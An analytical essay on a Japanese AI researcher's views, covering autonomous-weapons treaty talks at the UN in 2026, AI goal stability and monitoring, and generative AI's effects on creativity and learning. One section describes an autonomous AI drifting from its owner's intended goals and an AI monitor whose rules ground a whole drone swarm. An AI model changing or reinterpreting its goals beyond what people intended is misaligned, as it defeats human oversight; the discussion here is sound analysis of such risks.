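The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict and those that target people directly, and restricts all other autonomous weapons. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), argued in *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

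The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses both of Kurihara's dangers, since it could cover a type D swarm as well as a single type E weapon. A type C weapon that attacks only vehicles in a small area for an hour might remain legal. If, as he forecasts, each army delegates because it expects its enemies to do so, a rule that binds them all would also remove some of the pressure, provided that each could tell whether the others were complying. Compliance would be difficult to check, because the only difference between a drone that needs permission and one that doesn't may be its software.

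The United States opposes binding rules, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The US argues that governments could update a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argues that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The point about civilians is plausible for precise weapons in clear conditions. However, it supports allowing some autonomous weapons, which the ICRC's proposal would also do.

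### The UN talks in late 2026

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and adds a protocol for each kind of weapon. In early September 2026, its expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). 日本時事新聞 reports that the description covers systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening and can cause death. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

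That wording excludes a Tomahawk fired at a chosen building and generally includes weapons from type C upwards. It would also exclude Lavender, provided that people chose each target and the time of each strike. The group did recommend precautions against automation bias and limits on the duration and area of an attack. It also stated that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's members to start negotiating an instrument on LAWS. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block negotiations.

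That is roughly what happened at its review conference in Geneva in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, delegates had a draft under which they would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

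Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, also reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes a Swissinfo report that the United States was among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which nearly 100 countries had supported.

The expert group, which will meet for ten days a year, now has until 2028 to write a text and will then recommend whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new task is some progress, since the previous one was only to collect elements for a possible text. But Russia and the United States can each still block a binding protocol.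 Løvold concludes that states which want one will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could agree on a treaty without the countries that object, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

Japan has been cautious for this reason. In a submission to the UN in May 2024, the government said it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement at all. This commitment rules out little, since an officer who approves every name on a list without reading it is still involved. The government also asked for "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, and wanted the countries with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 could not find Japan's statements at the November conference in the published documents, so the 2024 submission remains the clearest guide to its position.

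### Fixed goals and AI monitors

Kurihara worries about more than weapons. In 2025 his list of unsolved technical problems included how to stop an autonomous AI from changing its own goal and where a machine that learns in order to win will end up.

Locking the goal would give only limited protection, because a machine can cause harm through how it interprets a fixed goal, as in the convoy example. Kurihara's categories also overlap. He places partner AI at type E, which pursues a goal people give it, but in the 2020 slides he describes autonomous AI as having a "meta-goal", the word he uses for type G. A partner told to "support my work" has to turn that into more specific goals, so it could end up pursuing something its owner never wanted without changing the original instruction.

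People could catch this more easily if they could read the system and intervene in it. Kurihara finds it odd to treat readability and controllability as problems specific to AI, since ordinary computer systems already have these problems. In his 2020 slides, he mentions the fault that stopped all trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 1 October that year. He argues that AI will make these problems worse and leave people less and less room to intervene.

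Kurihara's answer is to have AI monitor AI, which has the general advantage that a machine can watch far more activity, far faster, than a person can. But a monitor and the machines it watches also form a group of interacting AIs, and Kurihara warns that such a group can go wrong even when every member works properly. Suppose a monitor grounds any drone that leaves its assigned route, and the drones leave their routes to cover for a missing neighbour. If one drone drifts in the wind, the monitor grounds it. The next drone moves across to fill the gap, so the monitor grounds that one too, and this continues until the whole swarm is grounded.

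## Generative AI, human creativity and dependence

Kurihara worries that people may lose the ability to think for themselves because chatbots do so much of their thinking for them. He also wants Japan to use generative AI far more than it does, as a source of new ideas. Both views depend on a theory of creativity that he developed in articles and in a book for general readers, *AIにはできない* (What AI cannot do), published while he was president of JSAI. This account draws on his articles and an interview about the book.

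### Where new ideas come from

Kurihara says that neither AI nor people can create anything from nothing. Everything in a person's head came from experience or teaching. People can combine ideas they already have, or combine one of their own with one that somebody else brings up. Great discoveries only seem to come from nothing. Kurihara's 2024 paper attributes them to accidents, such as a failed experiment, that connect an unexpected idea with those already in the researcher's head.

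Kurihara's 2026 article adds that originality depends on how distant the ideas a person connects are. Anyone can combine two closely related ideas, so the result is dull. It also says that creation requires autonomy, because useful accidents happen to those who try things without knowing how they will turn out. If so, a chatbot that only answers questions has few such accidents, and they have to come from its users.

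This is plausible but hard to test, because people can describe almost any new idea in hindsight as a combination of older ones. The distance between two ideas is also hard to test if the only sign that they were far apart is that the result surprised people. A researcher could measure how often earlier texts mentioned the two ideas together, but Kurihara proposes no measure.

The theory also sets no limit on AI that it doesn't set on people. In *Japan will be a grand testing ground*, FRIDAY DIGITAL's interview about the book, Kurihara said that today's AI can answer questions but only humans can make discoveries and inventions. That claim is about AI's abilities in late 2024 and doesn't follow from the theory. In the 2024 paper, he thought it only a matter of time before AI overtook people in creative work, and quite likely that AI would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050.

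### ChatGPT in the meeting room

Kurihara told FRIDAY DIGITAL that asking ChatGPT a question is like asking tens or hundreds of millions of people, whereas a brainstorming session has five or six. People who regularly brainstorm together also know roughly what the others will say. He suggests in the 2024 paper that the smoking rooms of Japanese companies and universities were good places for innovation because people from different departments met there by chance.

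A chatbot's speed also matters because the writer gets comments while the story is still vivid. Colleagues may take days to comment on a draft, and by then the story has faded in the writer's mind. Kurihara reports that creators say this quick feedback changes how they think.

The difficult part of using ChatGPT is asking good questions, because it answers only what it is asked and a predictable question brings a predictable answer. Kurihara suspects that he himself uses only a fraction of its ability. He recommends giving it varied roles and situations, and treating it as one member of a human group. He says that someone who uses it alone will come up with nothing beyond their own ability.

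That last point is wrong if taken literally, because a system with so much knowledge can easily tell a lone user something new. But the user may be unable to recognise which answers are worth having, and Kurihara's best evidence is about this difficulty.

### TEZUKA2020

Osamu Tezuka (1928–1989), the creator of *Astro Boy*, is often called the god of manga. In 2019 Kioxia, a maker of memory chips, started a project to produce a new manga in Tezuka's style with AI, and Kurihara joined it. The original slogan was to bring Tezuka back to life and have the AI Tezuka draw. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The Philosophy Behind the Latest Osamu Tezuka x AI Project*, the team decided about a month before the official start that AI could not make a manga alone, so the AI would propose plots and characters and people would do the rest.

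For the plots, the team wrote out the stories of 160 of Tezuka's self-contained works. The AI system divided the storylines into 13 kinds of unit and built new plots from them. Ten of the new plots went to Makoto Tezuka, the artist's son, who led the creative side.

Some of the plots, especially the science fiction, were coherent enough to read as finished stories, and the engineers expected one of those to win. According to Kurihara's 2021 paper, the creators found them monotonous. In the 2024 paper he recalls comments such as "anyone could think of this". The creators preferred a plot that the engineers had considered nonsense. Its setting combined a philosopher, an actor, Greece and Hibiya (a district of central Tokyo), and it gave the writers the idea of a homeless hero. Makoto Tezuka said his father had worked in much the same way, and compared the method to a form of *rakugo* (comic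 storytelling) in which the performer makes up a story from three unrelated topics.

Characters were harder to generate. The team trained the system on 20,000 faces drawn by Tezuka, but he exaggerated expressions so much that it could not produce stable faces. Kioxia proposed transfer learning, with the system also trained on photographs of real people. Kurihara objected that this would defeat the purpose of the research. Makoto Tezuka helped change Kurihara's mind by pointing out that his own father had practised by copying real faces.

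The result was *Paidon* (ぱいどん), whose first part appeared in the magazine *Morning* on 27 February 2020. People laid out its panels and gave the hero a detailed past that never appears in the story. That summer, Kurihara said *Paidon* was still rough, but called it a first step towards AI that supports human creativity.

Kurihara concludes that professional creators can connect ideas that are too far apart for other people to connect. A simpler explanation is that the engineers judged the plots as finished products, while the creators judged them as raw material. If so, an engineer who had to write a manga might also have picked the odd plot. Kioxia's Ryohei Orihara told Google Arts & Culture that the engineers had been seeking perfection, while Makoto Tezuka wanted only inspiration.

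The case also does not show that the AI was necessary. If a *rakugo* performer can work from three unrelated topics, a writer might do as well with randomly chosen words. The team could have tested this by mixing the AI's plots with random ones and asking several creators to choose without knowing which was which. *Paidon* does show that a machine's output can be useful to an expert even when it is bad by its builders' standards.

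Kurihara also infers that AI's ideas most help people who are already good at making connections. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found nearly the opposite in an experiment published in 2024. About 300 people wrote very short stories, some alone and some with one or more ideas from GPT-4, and other people rated the results. The AI's ideas raised the ratings most for writers who had scored low on a creativity test and did little for those who had scored high. The writers were mostly amateurs working from sensible suggestions, so professionals given strange ones might still benefit as Kurihara says. The stories written with AI ideas also resembled one another more than those written without them. When everybody puts similar questions to the same model, the hundreds of millions of advisers start to give similar advice.

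### A new *Black Jack*

In 2023 Kurihara and Makoto Tezuka worked on another manga with AI, a new episode of *Black Jack*, Osamu Tezuka's series about a brilliant unlicensed surgeon. This time they used GPT-4, the large language model (LLM) that OpenAI had released that spring. According to ABS-CBN's *New 'Black Jack' manga episode to be released using AI*, the organisers said that *Paidon* had still needed a great deal of work from creators, and that generative AI could reduce that work.

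Asia News Network's *AI helps create new 'Black Jack' Manga episode* (2023) reports that the AI analysed the text of 200 episodes and, again, 20,000 faces. People then developed the plot in dialogue with it, designed new characters from images it generated, and drew every picture in the manga. According to Siliconera's *Mega Man Manga Artist Worked on AI Black Jack Chapter*, the film director Kaizo Hayashi, one of the creators, compared working with the AI to a conversation. In the 32-page story, published on 22 November 2023, Black Jack investigates tumours growing on an artificial heart that is supposed to be faultless.

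Makoto Tezuka said he was surprised that the AI had so clearly suggested the sanctity of life as a theme, and he called the result "a very 'Black Jack' work". Three years earlier, he had told Google Arts & Culture that the preciousness of life was at the core of everything his father made. So the AI had suggested the most central idea in the material, whereas the *Paidon* plot had been useful because it was odd. The second project shows that an LLM can help people write convincingly in an established style, but it gives little support to the theory about distant ideas.

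*物語の展開パターンの結合の特徴に基づく構造の自動生成* describes another attempt at the same series, this time without an LLM. The study analysed 219 episodes using 43 basic patterns of plot development and five types of relationship between characters. Software then built new story structures from the statistics, and experts judged that they captured the character of Tezuka's work. This evaluation tested resemblance, so a dull story could have passed it.

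Akita Publishing, which published the new episode, called AI a good partner and assistant but added that "it cannot read and enjoy this manga itself", the Taipei Times (2023) reported. On that view, someone still has to decide whether a story is any good. Kurihara has continued to build tools for people who make that judgment. *Interactive Story Generation System* (Watanabe, Kawamura et al., 2024), which he wrote with five others, describes a web application for writers who are unfamiliar with AI. The application is based on an LLM and an analysis of how stories are structured.

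### The mathematics of 2026

Kurihara wrote in 2024 that advanced logical and mathematical thinking was difficult for the Transformer, the network design behind LLMs, on its own. He described it as a device for learning how words connect. Two years later AI was solving major open problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In October an internal model at Anthropic found, without human input, the core of a method for solving 3-SAT, a logic problem, much faster than most researchers had thought possible.

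The literal statement is not contradicted, because it covers only what a Transformer can do "on its own", and thousands of cooperating agents with a proof checker are more than that. Kurihara also never said that AI would stay weak at reasoning, and in the same paper he called rapid progress in reasoning certain. But anyone who took the passage as a guide to what AI built on language models could soon do was badly misled, and the remark that only humans make discoveries is now out of date.

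Mathematical proofs can't refute Kurihara's claim about creation, because he defines creation as making something from nothing. Every proof, whether by a person or a machine, joins known definitions and methods in a new way. Since no proof could meet his definition, the claim is of very little use for predicting what AI will be able to do.

His account of joining ideas helps explain why AI succeeded so quickly in mathematics. Someone with 1,000 ideas can form 499,500 pairs, and a system with a million can form about 500 billion. Nearly all of these will be useless, but a computer can check a finished mathematical proof, so AI can try enormous numbers of combinations and discard the failures. No program can check in the same way whether a homeless philosopher in Hibiya will make a good manga.

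The results count against the 2026 article's claim that generative AI cannot produce anything beyond what it has learned. An AI that tries an argument and finds that it fails has learned something that was not in its training data. Kurihara credits this kind of productive failure for great discoveries. His claim that creation needs autonomy is better supported, since the systems that made these advances could try things and respond to what happened.

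### What people lose by handing over the work

Kurihara argues that if AI supplies the ideas, the value lies in people's ability to connect them, which he thinks is declining. He accepts that every technology weakens something. Cars weaken legs, calculators weaken arithmetic, and software that converts typed sounds into Chinese characters weakens handwriting. People put up with this because they can do more with the tools than without them.

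He thinks LLMs are different because people first used them to summarise long documents and write the minutes of meetings. To do this well, a person has to understand a long text and find what several opinions have in common, which is advanced thinking and close to the ability to connect. People who stop practising it get worse at it, so they need the AI more and practise even less. He expects a small group to use AI well and create more and more value while most people become dependent to some degree. His example of where dependence can lead is Lavender, the Israeli targeting system.

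In the same article, Kurihara is enthusiastic about AI summaries. He says that reading is the slowest part of working with a report, and that if AI does it in minutes, people can concentrate on judgement. But they need to be able to judge the summary, and they learned to do that by reading. He could answer that experienced professionals can safely skip work that beginners still have to do. He doesn't make this distinction himself, though it would fit his emphasis on childhood.

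Kurihara thinks children learn to connect ideas by dealing with a complicated world. A sandbox engages all five senses, while a video engages hardly any. At school, children have to get along with people they dislike, but on social media they can cut those people off and gather with others who agree with them. Parks and school playgrounds, he says, are closed to children who want to play, and children read less. He suspects that too much screen-based teaching in primary school does more harm than good. He told FRIDAY DIGITAL that he agreed with Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, and he advised adults to read novels and philosophy rather than business books. Much of this may be right, but he offers it as observation and gives no data.

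Some of his hopes for AI are also in tension with the warning. He told FRIDAY DIGITAL that AI would do the tedious work while people did what they liked, and compared this to Rome, where slaves did the unwelcome work and philosophy and art flourished. But reading reports is tedious work, and he argues that people should keep doing it. The Roman comparison has a problem too, because former slaves, such as the playwright Terence and the philosopher Epictetus, produced some of that art and philosophy.

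His remedy for misinformation raises the same difficulty. In the 2024 paper he argues that people evolved to deal with physical things, which carry signs of their condition. Anyone who has eaten a rotten apple knows what a brown patch means. A quotation cut out of a politician's speech carries no such sign, and there is far too much information for people to check the source of each item. He therefore doubts that people should use the internet directly. He imagines each person with an AI companion that works with other people's AIs to choose varied and useful information. The companion could protect people from lies, but it would also do much of the selecting and comparing that he wants them to practise. He says life with AI must still include hardship and obstacles, because people would otherwise have no reason to move forward, but he doesn't say which obstacles the companion should leave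 in place.

### Brakes in education

Kurihara edited *AI Ethics*, which appeared in January 2026, partly in response to this problem. Its chapters are only about 10,000 Japanese characters each, and he calls the book a collection of problem statements and a starting point. The contributors don't all share his priorities. One contributor, a fellow member of JSAI's ethics board, writes in Hokkaido University's *New Book Coming Out Soon* (2026) that their chapter is about making language models more transparent and easier to modify. Kurihara had doubted the value of transparency two years earlier.

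When Kurihara introduced the book in April 2026, he complained that Japan had an accelerator for AI but hardly discussed the need for brakes in education. He said he had not seen a politician speak about the importance of education in the past year or two, perhaps because it wins no votes. He overstates the silence a little, because the education ministry issued guidelines on generative AI in schools in 2023 and revised them in 2024, though these don't establish how much harm there is to prevent.

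*I am not thinking anymore, just following the path* (2025) is a study of how 16 digital comic authors delegated work to generative AI. Researchers watched them use it to develop a storyline and to design and draw characters. All 16 had used such tools before, and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether delegation made anyone worse at the work.

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In mathematics practice sessions, some students had only their usual materials, some had a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints teachers had prepared and did not give away answers. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary version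 did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI, although they didn't think they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

This is good evidence for part of what Kurihara fears. People can do better work with AI while learning less, and may not notice. It doesn't show a general decline in thinking, since the students were teenagers who studied a few topics in one subject, and none of it concerns tablets in primary schools. The tutor's result also suggests that the most useful limit may be on what the AI reveals, which a school can control without banning AI.
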